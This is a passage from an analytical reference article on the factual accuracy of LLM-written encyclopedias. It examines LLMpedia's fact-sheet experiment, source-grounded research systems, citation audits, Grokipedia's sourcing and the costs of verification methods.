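Halupedia, a 2026 encyclopedia of invented subjects, is an extreme case of consistency without outside evidence. It reportedly keeps its inventions consistent, so comparing its statements with one another would reveal little about whether they are true. Methods that check a model's statements against each other have the same weakness, because a false claim that the model makes every time passes as easily as a true one.

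## What the self-grounding experiment found

Saeed and Razniewski tested self-grounding in one experiment with GPT-5-mini. They varied whether the model wrote a fact sheet before the article and whether it gave each link a confidence score. They also varied its reasoning between "minimal" and "low", two of OpenAI's settings for how much step-by-step text the model produces before it answers. The model wrote 5,000 articles in each of the eight resulting configurations. The judge checked up to ten claims from each of 500 sampled articles against the full Wikipedia article on the same subject.

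| Fact sheet | Links | Reasoning | True | False | Unverifiable | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Plain | Minimal | 89.5% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 94.7% |
| Yes | Plain | Minimal | 93.0% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 96.2% |
| No | Scored | Minimal | 89.7% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 94.5% |
| Yes | Scored | Minimal | 93.7% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 96.3% |
| No | Plain | Low | 84.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 90.7% |
| Yes | Plain | Low | 89.3% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 93.9% |
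| No | Scored | Low | 85.4% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 92.1% |
| Yes | Scored | Low | 92.2% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 95.3% |

Articles written with a fact sheet did better on every measure in all four comparisons. On average, the unverifiable rate fell from 6.7% to 3.8% (a 44% relative drop), the false rate fell from 6.1% to 4.2% (a 31% relative drop), and the true rate rose from 87.3% to 92.1%. With ten checked claims per article, that is about one fewer false or unverifiable claim for every two articles.

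Saeed and Razniewski describe the reduction in unverifiable claims as the main benefit. Three of the four comparisons fit this description, but with plain links and low reasoning, the false rate fell more (2.7 percentage points) than the unverifiable rate (2.1).

Scoring the links lowered the false and unverifiable rates by roughly half a point each. A large effect would have been surprising, because the scores measure how relevant a link is, not whether the sentence around it is true.

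### Could the differences be chance?

Saeed and Razniewski give no confidence intervals for these results. The margins below are a rough estimate made for this reference, using standard deviations from a different test in the first version of the paper, which covered a thousand heavily edited Wikipedia titles. In that test, the standard deviation between articles (roughly, how far a typical article's rate is from the average) was 24.6 points for the true rate, 18.0 for the false rate and 15.6 for the unverifiable rate.

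The article is a better unit for this calculation than the claim, because errors cluster. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the claims in that article will be wrong. In the test on the thousand titles, 8.4% of the claims were false. If errors had been independent, the false rate would have had a standard deviation of about 9 points across articles with ten claims, half the reported figure.

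For a comparison between two configurations with 500 articles each, the 95% margin is:

Margin = 1.96 × √2 × standard deviation / √500

Averaging four independent comparisons halves it.

| Change with a fact sheet, in points | True | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain links, minimal reasoning | +3.5 | −0.9 | −2.6 |
| Scored links, minimal reasoning | +4.0 | −1.1 | −2.9 |
| Plain links, low reasoning | +4.7 | −2.7 | −2.1 |
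| Scored links, low reasoning | +6.8 | −2.7 | −4.1 |
| *Rough margin for one comparison* | ±3.0 | ±2.2 | ±1.9 |
| Average of the four | +4.8 | −1.9 | −2.9 |
| *Rough margin for the average* | ±1.5 | ±1.1 | ±1.0 |

The rise in the true rate is larger than the margin in every row, so it is probably real. The fall in the false rate is less certain. With minimal reasoning, which Saeed and Razniewski used for the million-article run, the false rate fell by about one point, which is within the margin of 2.2. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a fact sheet reduces false claims at that setting.

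The experiment also doesn't establish that a fact sheet reduces unverifiable claims more than false ones. On average, the unverifiable rate fell by 1.1 points more than the false rate, but the margin of error for that difference, calculated the same way, is about 1.4 points. In the exception, plain links with low reasoning, the false rate fell by 0.6 points more, which could easily be chance too.

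These margins could be somewhat too wide, because the thousand titles had a higher false rate than most of the eight configurations, and a lower rate usually comes with a smaller spread. They could also be somewhat too narrow, because the rates cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia article, so fewer than 500 articles may count in each configuration. If Wikipedia covered 84% of the subjects, the margins would be about 9% wider.

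A bigger unknown is whether the eight samples contain the same subjects. Saeed and Razniewski call the sample fixed and give a single random seed for it, but each configuration may have built its own list of subjects from its own links. If the subjects were the same, a difficult one would lower both scores in a comparison, and the margin of error should be narrower. If they were different, part of the improvement could have come from the choice of subjects. For example, a model that has just listed the best-known facts about Vannevar Bush might link to better-known people and institutions, which are easier to check. The paper doesn't report what share of each configuration's subjects have a Wikipedia article, which would help show whether this happened.

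### Which judging instructions produced the results

The table of eight configurations is identical in both versions of the paper, although the rates for the random sample and the thousand titles changed greatly. In the revised version, Saeed and Razniewski write that the printed judging instructions apply to all the results. This is hard to accept for the self-grounding experiment, because judging the articles again would almost certainly have changed some of the table's figures.

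The rates also suggest that the experiment used the earlier judging. The first row of the table, which uses the same settings as the million-article run, has a false rate of 4.5% and an unverifiable rate of 6.0%. In the revised results for that run, the false rate is at most 2.0% at every hop. In the first version, the false rate was 4.0% at hop 1 and 7.0% at hop 3, and the unverifiable rate was 1.0% at hop 1 and 8.8% at hop 3. The experiment's rates fall between those figures, about where a sample of subjects close to Bush should be.

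The earlier judge probably counted omissions as contradictions. If so, some claims in the "false" column belong in the "unverifiable" column. The true rate is more reliable because moving those claims wouldn't change it.

If nine in ten of the false verdicts in this experiment became unverifiable, about the same share that disappeared on the thousand titles, a fact sheet would lower the average false rate from 0.6% to 0.4% and the average unverifiable rate from 12.1% to 7.6%. Saeed and Razniewski would then be right that the benefit is mostly fewer unverifiable claims, and the 31% reduction in false claims would be a difference of 0.2 points, too small for this experiment to detect. Running the current judge on the same articles would show how many of the false verdicts actually change.

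### Subjects close to the starting point

The experiment probably included few obscure subjects. In the main run, 58 subjects were one link from Bush, 2,344 were two links away and 40,923 were three links away. If each configuration grew in the same way, about half of the subjects in a run of 5,000 articles would have been within two links of Bush, and the rest would have been three links away.

Unverifiable claims are a much bigger problem at later hops, reaching 43% at hop 6 in the revised results. Nobody has tested a fact sheet on such subjects or on those in the random sample, so the effect there could be larger or smaller than the 44% reduction. If the same reduction applied to the random sample, its unverifiable rate would fall from 30.5% to about 17%. With only five facts about a village, a model might list those five and write a plainer article, or it might fill the sheet with guesses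 and then write the article as if they were true.

The experiment used only GPT-5-mini. Llama-3.3-70B might improve more, since it has more unsupported claims to remove, or less, if its fact sheets are worse. Saeed and Razniewski also did not check these articles against web pages. If the fact sheet only steers an article toward what Wikipedia contains, the improvement should be smaller when the article is checked against other evidence.

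### How ten claims can hide lost detail

An article can score higher by including fewer facts. Suppose GPT-5-mini writes about a school without a fact sheet and includes 40 checkable facts, 34 of which Wikipedia supports. With a fact sheet, it includes only 15, of which Wikipedia supports 14. If the ten claims the judge picks are typical of each article, the expected true rates are 85% and 93%. The second article scores higher but has 20 fewer supported facts. The results don't show this loss because the judge picks only ten claims from each article.

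Articles could also become vaguer. "The school opened in the early twentieth century" is more likely to be correct and to be supported by Wikipedia than "The school opened in March 1920", but each counts as one claim. If a fact sheet leads the model to leave out months, middle names and exact figures, the false and unverifiable rates could both fall without any improvement in the model's knowledge.

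The paper gives no word counts for the eight configurations. LLMpedia's target length should prevent very short articles, but not padded ones. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* that earlier studies found longer answers tend to be less precise. If self-grounded articles were shorter, that alone could explain some of the improvement.

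Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that their measures don't cover completeness or omission, and add in their companion paper that even a perfect score would apply only to the ten or so sampled claims. Readers also can't easily compare the articles for themselves. The LLMpedia website lists 30 collections besides the main encyclopedia, including one for each combination of topic, model and editorial stance, but none is labeled as self-grounded.

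A better test would extract every checkable claim and report the number of supported claims per article alongside the true rate. It could also take a fixed list of important facts from each Wikipedia article and count how many the generated article includes. Either measure would show the loss in the school example.

### More reasoning, more errors

Articles were less accurate with low reasoning than with minimal reasoning, one of the experiment's clearer results. The average false rate rose from 4.0% to 6.3%, and the average unverifiable rate rose from 4.5% to 6.0%. The true rate fell in all four comparisons, by an average of 3.6 percentage points, more than twice the rough margin. Precision fell by 1.0 to 4.0 points.

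Extra reasoning lowered the true rate less when the model had a fact sheet. Without one, the rate fell by 4.9 points with plain links and 4.3 points with scored links. With one, it fell by 3.7 and 1.5 points. Reasoning and fact sheets both give the model more of its own text to work from before it writes the article, but reasoning lowered the true rate and fact sheets raised it. A fact sheet's benefit must therefore depend on the kind of text it adds, not just the amount.

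Saeed and Razniewski suggest that longer reasoning adds speculative detail, but they didn't count details or examine the reasoning to check this. The earlier judging also makes the rise in false claims less certain than the fall in supported ones.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with short questions. They tested 14 models with different amounts of reasoning and no access to outside sources. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens (word pieces). For most models, more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy.

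This happened mainly because the models attempted more questions. When gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, reasoned more on SimpleQA, 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer with less reasoning. In one example, it went from "maybe in 2005" to near certainty about that wrong year, making up supporting details along the way. In an encyclopedia article, a wrong answer like this would correspond to a detail that the model would otherwise have left out, so the finding fits Saeed and Razniewski's explanation.

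Other results seem to contradict it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 20.6% to 27.9% on a corrected version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 56.9% on EntityQuestions, a set of simpler questions built from templates. Most of the questions needed only one fact, with nothing to work out in steps. Calderon and colleagues likewise argue that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

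The results disagree partly because they compare different amounts of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues accept that some reasoning can be better than none, and their finding is about increasing it in a model that already reasons. But this can't fully explain the LLMpedia result, since minimal and low reasoning are both small amounts. A more important reason is probably that an article has more room for extra details than a short answer.

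### Later evidence on fact lists

No replication of the self-grounding experiment seems to have appeared. The companion paper from September 2026 reports no new test of fact sheets.

The closest later test is part of Gekhman and colleagues' study. They had a language model extract a short list of facts from the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for a question, and they removed anything that merely repeated the question or gave away the answer. Then they asked Gemini the question again with reasoning switched off and the list in the input. As a control, they replaced the list with meaningless text of similar length.

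On both sets of questions, the model was considerably more likely to get at least one of several sampled answers right with the facts than with the meaningless text. The short list of facts recovered most of the gain that full reasoning had given. For example, when asked who the tenth king of Nepal was, the model named Jitari Malla without reasoning. It correctly named Birendra when given its own list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given the meaningless text.

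This is good evidence that a model's own facts can help it recall others. LLMpedia's experiment could not separate this effect from the selection of safer facts. The evidence doesn't show that recall explains LLMpedia's result, because the questions had short answers and the model could not choose what to write about.

There is also a limit to what self-grounding can add. Zhao and colleagues consider any method that only sends requests to a trained model and combines its replies, a description that fits a fact sheet followed by an article. Let *A* be the correct answer to a question *c*, *M* the trained model, *T* everything the model writes along the way and *R* the final answer. Then:

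I(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ I(*A*; *T* | *c*) ≤ I(*A*; *M* | *c*)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality means the final answer can't carry more information about the truth than the model's weights already did. For example, if the weights contain nothing about a person's birthday and all 365 dates are equally likely, the inequality implies at least an 88% chance that the model fails to give the right date, however many fact sheets it writes. (The bound is loose, since a guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time.) A fact sheet can therefore improve an article by helping the model recall facts it has stored or leave out those it hasn't, but it can't supply a missing fact.

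Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often the model answers correctly when its own facts are wrong. They sampled 100 pieces of reasoning for each question and used Gemini with web search to check every fact in them. On the corrected SimpleQA, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. But even among pieces of reasoning for the same question, those with a false fact led to correct answers less often.

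## What grounding in outside sources changes

A fact sheet can't supply a fact that the model never learned, but an outside source can. In source grounding, software finds texts about the subject and the model writes from them, usually in four steps:

1. Search: the software turns the subject into queries and sends them to a search engine.
2. Select: it picks some of the results and cuts them down to passages or notes.
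3. Write: the model writes the article with those passages in its input.
4. Cite: the model adds references to the pages it used.

A mistake at one step can go unnoticed in later steps. If the search for a school returns a page about another school of the same name, the model can copy the founding year and cite the page correctly but still give the wrong year.

STORM, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early system for writing Wikipedia-like articles this way. Before writing, it simulates conversations in which one model asks questions about the subject and another answers them from web pages, and then it builds an outline. It then writes the article with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the cited sources supported about 85% of STORM's statements (citation recall) and that about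 85% of its citations supported the statements they were attached to (citation precision). Most of STORM's errors were inaccurate paraphrases or connections that weren't in the sources, and few involved invented sources.

One current example is Nvidia's AI-Q, a deep research system that searches the web and writes long, cited reports on request, though not specifically encyclopedia articles. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe how it divides the work among several components, each run by a language model. A planner drafts an outline, a searcher condenses web pages into summaries and short extracts, and a researcher turns these into notes with citations. An orchestrator then assembles the notes into a report and revises it.

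A fact can therefore be rewritten several times before it reaches the report, a process that Hirsch and colleagues compare to a game of telephone. They checked samples of each component's output against its input. Mistakes appeared in 3.8% of the searcher's extracts from single pages, 62.0% of the sentences in its summaries of several pages, and 70.8% of the sentences in the researcher's notes. In MS-Agent, a similar system, 0.9% of the sentences in single-page summaries had mistakes. Models seem to be good at condensing one page and much worse at keeping track of which fact came from which page. These comparisons are not controlled, because the components run on different models.

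### A narrower question

A checker of an LLMpedia article has to find out whether any evidence supports a claim. If the claim has a citation, a reader can check whether the cited page contains it, usually by opening one link. As with a summary, a fact that the model adds from outside the source is a fault even if it is true.

Suppose an article states that a school opened in 1850 and cites a page about its art programs that gives no date. The citation doesn't support the claim, but the claim may still be true. If another page that the system retrieved gives 1850, an editor only has to change the reference. If no retrieved page gives the year, the model probably supplied it from parametric memory, and the editor has to search for a source that may not exist. An auditor who opens only the cited page can't tell these cases apart.

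Facts are often missing from one good source and present in another. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked claims from model-written biographies against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported.

Hirsch and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure in reports from three open-source systems on 20 research questions. They counted a sentence as a hallucination if nothing a component had received supported it. They counted a citation mistake if the support was there but the citation was missing or incomplete, or if the supporting text was itself uncited. The last column below is an estimate made for this reference and assumes that errors are spread evenly over the sentences that failed.

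| System | Citation recall | Hallucinations as a share of errors | Estimated share of sentences hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

MS-Agent has far lower citation recall than AI-Q, but it is estimated to make up slightly less. Its recall is low partly because its reports sometimes cite the system's internal notes instead of web pages. Readers can't check those sentences, but the model did take them from something it had read. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, often cited real sources for statistics it had invented.

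These labels are approximate. The automated judge matched the human consensus on 76% of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q. A "hallucination" here is a statement missing from the material the component received, so it could still be true and documented elsewhere. Showing that no source anywhere supports a claim would take a much wider search than any of these checks made.

### How often citations fail

Wiki Education is a nonprofit whose programs bring in about 19% of new active editors on the English Wikipedia. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, which it published in January 2026, describes what its staff found when they checked program participants' work for AI-written text. They ran 3,078 articles created since 2022 through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

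Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented references, fewer than expected. More than two thirds of the articles failed verification, meaning they attributed information to a real and relevant source that did not contain it. This problem is harder to see than an invented reference. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

This is strong evidence that a plausible reference proves little, but weaker evidence about source grounding. The review doesn't establish whether the chatbots had searched the web. Some may have written from parametric memory and then added plausible references, so the sources never shaped the text. The review also gives no failure rate for the articles that Pangram did not flag, and human editors can misread sources too.

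Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that, as of the middle of the year, chatbots still frequently attributed claims to sources that don't contain them. When Pangram flags text in a live article, Wiki Education staff now remove it and ask the contributor to quote the source passage that supports each claim.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required web searches. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. But the share of citations whose facts were supported, as judged by a language model, ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who checks only that a link opens and the page looks relevant would miss most of these failures.

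The scoring may exaggerate the problem. If a passage ended with one citation, the software applied that citation to every uncited sentence before it, including any it was not meant to support. The judge also compared a sentence with each of its citations separately, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail both comparisons.

More searching made the citations worse. With a limit of two tool calls, such as searches, 79% of GPT-5.4's citations and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's passed the fact check. With a limit of 150, the figures were 17% and 58%. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell 33 percentage points between limits of two and ten calls, but only nine between ten and 100. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. The scoring may also have contributed, because a model that has read more pages is likely to combine more of them in one sentence.

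The results for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, are much better. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They split the overviews into claims and used a language model to compare 98,020 of these with the text of the cited pages. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. Of all the claims checked, 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% were claims on which the cited pages disagreed.

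Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, including all 60 verdicts of a problem. But the software did not read social media or video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some other apparent failures came from weather forecasts and school closings, which changed before the researchers captured the page.

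The audits set tests of very different difficulty:

| Audit | Material | Test | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki Education | 178 articles flagged as AI-written | Staff compared the text with its cited sources | More than two thirds of articles |
| Onweller and colleagues | Reports by 11 leading models | Each sentence against each of its citations | 23–61% of citations |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Reports by three open-source systems | Each sentence against all of its citations | 41–93% of sentences |
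| Xu and colleagues | Google AI Overviews | Each claim against every page the overview cited | 11.0% of claims |

Google's figure is the lowest partly because a claim counted as supported if any cited page supported it. The figures also depend on the judge. In the audit of Reddit Answers, the two verifiers disagreed about how much was unsupported. Readers therefore can't use the table to rank the systems, but it does show that real sources often don't support the claims that cite them.

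Better sources would not necessarily help. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little relation to how faithfully the overviews reflected them. A more direct remedy is to remove steps between the source page and the report. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Simply telling it not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6%. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so either gain could be due to chance.

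### Grokipedia as a test case

xAI has not disclosed how it produces Grokipedia's articles, but Musk has given a rough account. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, reports his description on a podcast four days after the launch. His team told the chatbot Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", using research from the rest of the internet.

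Saeed and Razniewski looked for signs of this process in the published articles. In one, they found traces of the model's tool calls, which are internal messages asking other software to do something, such as run a search. Other articles merged different people. One combined a politician with a basketball player, and another combined three men named Martin Schmidt. They concluded that Grokipedia probably writes from retrieved text and does not reliably separate people or passages.

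On the thousand heavily edited titles, Grokipedia's wording was closer to Wikipedia's than LLMpedia's was. The main measure, TF-IDF cosine similarity, compares how often two texts use the same words and gives more weight to rare words. It runs from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the same words in the same proportions. Grokipedia averaged 0.493 and LLMpedia 0.256. Their scores for similarity in meaning were much closer together, at 0.811 for Grokipedia and 0.773 for LLMpedia, as one would expect of articles on the same subjects.

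The tool traces are better evidence of retrieval than the similarity scores. A model trained on Wikipedia can reproduce some of its wording from memory, and Grokipedia's articles were more than three times as long as LLMpedia's, so they had more room to share Wikipedia's vocabulary. Merged identities are not conclusive either, since a model can confuse namesakes without searching.

More direct evidence comes from *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), which uses 883,858 articles, nearly all of Grokipedia, collected in the days after its launch. A notice on 56% of them stated that Grok had adapted the content from Wikipedia, and those articles carried a public log of Grok's edits. Some articles without the notice also contained passages copied from Wikipedia. One, on an Indian power station, repeated Wikipedia's typo "Commissioned on 1996". Much of Grokipedia therefore almost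 certainly began as Wikipedia text.

Grokipedia is derived from Wikipedia, yet it had a lower true rate against Wikipedia than LLMpedia, which was written without looking anything up. An exact copy of Wikipedia would score almost 100%, but Grokipedia's articles on the thousand titles averaged 7,376 words and Wikipedia's averaged 4,105, so a large part of each typical Grokipedia article must be new. Some of the additions could be correct facts that Wikipedia leaves out. When Saeed and Razniewski used curated web pages as evidence instead, Grokipedia's deficit shrank from about 7 points to about 3, which suggests that Wikipedia's gaps explain part of the difference. But Grokipedia's false rate was higher than LLMpedia's with both kinds of evidence.

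Neither check opened the sources that Grokipedia cites. Tuquero did this for a few articles, and the results show both kinds of failure. The entry on the military term "culminating point" correctly credited the idea to Carl von Clausewitz but cited the wrong chapter of his book. The entry on the Canadian singer Feist said that her father died in May 2021 and cited a list of songs from 2017, which could not have reported it. The date may be right, but a reader would need another source to check it. The entry on Monday was nearly identical to Wikipedia's but had dropped all 22 of its references, so readers could no longer use them to check the text.

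### When the source itself is weak

A sentence can match its cited source and still be false, because the source may be wrong. This is more likely with self-published pages, which nobody but the author has to approve.

In Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025), the writer compared his own entries on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Grokipedia's article cited his personal website in 23 of its 98 citations (23%), compared with 3 of 29 (10%) on Wikipedia. Wikipedia accepts only limited claims from people about themselves, so its editors had less material, and Grokipedia's article was almost five times as long. It was also extremely flattering. This is only one person's entry, but it shows that a long article with many citations can rely heavily on its subject's own account.

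The article also gave a made-up subtitle for his first book. His website presumably gives the real one, so the model apparently had the right source available and still got the subtitle wrong.

Triedman and Mantzarlis found weak sources across all of Grokipedia. In their study, 5.5% of its articles cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's articles. Grokipedia's most-cited sources also included more social networks and other sites with user-generated content than Wikipedia's did.

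Later comparisons agree that the two encyclopedias use sources differently. Trinity College Dublin reports that researchers there and at Technological University Dublin matched nearly 18,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages with Grokipedia articles. Many pairs were very similar, but a substantial group differed markedly in style, sources and political leaning. *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources* (Dolan, 2026) seems from its title to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found that Grokipedia cites twice as many sources as Wikipedia. Article length probably explains the conflict. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), which now includes data from September 2026, found fewer citations per 1,000 words on Grokipedia, both for heavily edited articles and for 200 articles on core topics. It also found a smaller share of academic and news sources. These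 comparisons cover which sources Grokipedia cites and how many, not whether those sources support the text.

### Outside sources or the model's own facts

Self-grounding reduced unverifiable claims in LLMpedia's experiment, but only source grounding can add a village's latest population figure or an award from last month. Source grounding can also expose mistakes. For example, a retrieved biography might give Vannevar Bush's birthplace as Everett when the model would have written Chelsea. The model avoids the mistake only if it follows the biography instead of its own memory.

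Outside sources bring their own errors, such as the power station's typo or the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues found within Wikipedia. They also make new mix-ups possible. A search for "Martin Schmidt" can return pages about several men, and the model has to sort out which facts belong to which man. Shared names also cause problems when a model writes from parametric memory. If LLMpedia's software finds two subjects with the same plain name, such as Dresden in Germany and Dresden in Maine, it treats the second as a repeat of the first, so only one of them gets its own article.

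Retrieval also makes it harder to tell what the model learned in training, because a correct sentence might come from a retrieved page, from training or from both. Saeed and Razniewski avoided retrieval because they wanted to study the model's own knowledge. But Hirsch and colleagues could trace many sentences back to the text behind them because they had complete logs from each system. Grokipedia's readers have no such logs, so they can't tell whether an unsupported sentence came from a misread page or from Grok's training.

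In a 2022 test by Yu and colleagues, self-written documents slightly outperformed retrieved ones. This is weak evidence about encyclopedia articles, because many of the trivia questions were about facts that a large model could be expected to know. The comparison of LLMpedia with Grokipedia is also inconclusive, because they differ in models, instructions and article length as well as in their use of sources.

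A fair test would have one model write about the same subjects with no preparation, with a fact sheet it wrote itself, and with retrieved pages. The subjects should include obscure ones and people who share a name. Researchers would count the supported, false and unverifiable claims in every article, and check each citation in the source-grounded ones. They would have to judge all the articles against evidence that the retrieval system couldn't use. Otherwise, a model that copied Wikipedia, errors included, could earn a nearly perfect score when its article was checked against Wikipedia.

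## What each method costs and when it is worth using

Saeed and Razniewski report that using a fact sheet raised the cost of generating articles by about 33%, or roughly $850 per million articles. Without one, the cost must have been about $2,600 per million ($850 / 0.33), or about a quarter of a cent per article. They spent about $3,500 on paid model services for the whole project, including experiments and claim checking, so fact sheets would have added about 25% to that total.

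OpenAI's *GPT-5 mini* page lists $0.25 per million tokens that the model reads and $2.00 per million that it writes. Saeed and Razniewski paid half that by using batch mode, which can take up to 24 hours to return results. Writing costs eight times as much as reading, so most of the cost of a fact sheet comes from generating its text. At $1.00 per million written tokens, $850 pays for up to 850 tokens per article, or about 640 words, so the fact sheets were probably much longer than the six-line example about Vannevar Bush.

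### Was it right to leave the fact sheet out?

Saeed and Razniewski left fact sheets out of the million-article run to save money and keep the process simple. They reported that the settings they used scored 1.6 points lower on precision and 4.2 points lower on true rate than the best of the eight configurations.

Precision understates the loss because it leaves out unverifiable claims, where the fact sheet helped most, so the true rate is the better guide. With the paper's settings, 10.5% of claims were false or unverifiable, compared with 6.3% in the best configuration. That 40% reduction is too large to call "the last few points of peak performance", as the first version of the paper did.

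The price of each additional supported claim is easy to estimate. With ten checked claims per article, a million articles have 10 million checked claims, and 4.2% of those is 420,000. Dividing $850 by 420,000 gives about a fifth of a cent. This assumes that the effect in the experiment would hold across the whole corpus, although the experiment probably covered mostly subjects close to Bush. Other assumptions give higher prices:

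| Assumption | Additional supported claims per million articles | Price of each |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 4.2 points in every article | 420,000 | 0.20 cents |
| Gain of 3.5 points (a fact sheet with plain links) | 350,000 | 0.24 cents |
| Gain of 4.2 points, but only for the 56.7% of subjects with a Wikipedia article | 238,000 | 0.36 cents |
| Gain of 1.2 points (4.2 minus the rough margin of error) | 120,000 | 0.71 cents |

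Even the last price is under a cent, but these prices don't account for facts an article might lose outside the ten checked claims.

Saving money was therefore a weak reason to leave out the fact sheet. Simplicity was a better one, because Saeed and Razniewski wanted to study what a model writes from memory, and every extra step makes the results harder to interpret and reproduce. The same choice would be harder to defend in an encyclopedia built for readers.

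### What the alternatives would cost

Prices have changed since the LLMpedia run. OpenAI now lists GPT-5 mini as deprecated and recommends GPT-6.1 Terra for most new work of this kind. It also sells a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, which it launched in September 2026 at half its predecessor's price or less, as Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list includes a half-price rate for Luna of $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.25 per million written. At that rate:

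Cost per million articles = tokens read per article × $0.05 + tokens written per article × $0.25

The costs and token counts below are estimates. They assume that a draft takes 1,500 tokens to write, including link markup, and that a web search returns 8,000 tokens of text. As a check, the token counts for the fact sheet give a cost of $750 at GPT-5 mini's batch prices, fairly close to the published $850.

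| Added step | Extra model calls per article | Tokens read / written | Estimated cost per million articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact sheet | 1 | 1,200 / 600 | $210 |
| Check ten claims against a Wikipedia article | 2 | 5,300 / 800 | $470 |
| Ask ten questions about the draft, then revise it | 12 | 6,000 / 2,200 | $850 |
| Write five drafts and merge them | 5 | 14,000 / 7,500 | $2,600 |
| Write from one web search | 0 | 8,000 / 0 | $10,400 |
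| Check ten claims with one web search each | 11 | 81,800 / 800 | $104,000 |
| Have a person check ten claims | 0 | None | $15 million |

The last row is based on an assumed three minutes per claim at $30 an hour, or $1.50 per claim. The checking rows cover only finding problems, except the row for questions about the draft, which also covers a revision.

The web searches cost far more than the model. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 searches, so one search for each of a million subjects costs $10,000, before any charge for the model. Each search costs nearly 50 times as much as a fact sheet. With five searches per article, the total would be about $52,000. Other search services charge different prices, and Wikipedia articles are free to download, so retrieval from Wikipedia alone could cost only a few hundred dollars.

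Saeed and Razniewski limited their audit to 2,010 subjects because checking claims is expensive at the scale of a million articles. By these estimates, checking ten claims per article against Wikipedia would now cost less in model calls than the fact sheets would have cost them. Checking claims that Wikipedia doesn't settle is the expensive part, and those claims make up most of the problem. Saeed and Razniewski also rejected repeated sampling as too expensive; at their prices, five complete runs would have cost about $13,000.

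The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice of method. A fact sheet would cost about $2,100 per million articles with GPT-6.1 Terra, whose half-price rates are ten times Luna's. These estimates don't measure how well a method would work with either model.

### Delay and failed steps

In batch mode, the delay depends on how many steps have to wait for one another. A fact sheet has to be finished before the article, so it can delay the article by up to 24 hours. Checking a draft with questions can take up to three more days, one each for writing the questions, answering all ten at once, and revising the draft. LLMpedia's main run went out to hop 6. If its software had finished each hop before starting the next, fact sheets could have delayed the run by up to about a week. Immediate processing avoids the wait but costs twice as much.

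Every added step can also fail. LLMpedia's software retries a failed request several times and then drops the subject entirely, so that no article goes ahead with a missing or faulty part. If one call in a thousand failed permanently, the encyclopedia would lose about 1,000 articles per million by adding a fact sheet, and about 12,000 by adding the twelve calls for checking a draft. Other subjects might never appear because only the lost articles would have linked to them. The software could instead write the article without a fact sheet when that step fails, as long as it recorded which articles lacked one.

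### Paying with detail

A model can also make its articles more reliable by declining to write about a subject, leaving out a doubtful claim, or making it vaguer. These options may cost little money, but they give the reader less information.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measured this trade-off. In its method, a model writes a text, splits it into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. If a claim scores below a chosen threshold, the model writes increasingly vague versions of it, such as "March 1920", "1920" and "1920s" for "March 3, 1920". The software keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or removes the claim if none does. The model then combines the remaining claims into a text.

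To measure how much detail survives, they count how many things of the same kind a statement fits:

Information = 1 − log(number that fit the statement) / log(number of that kind)

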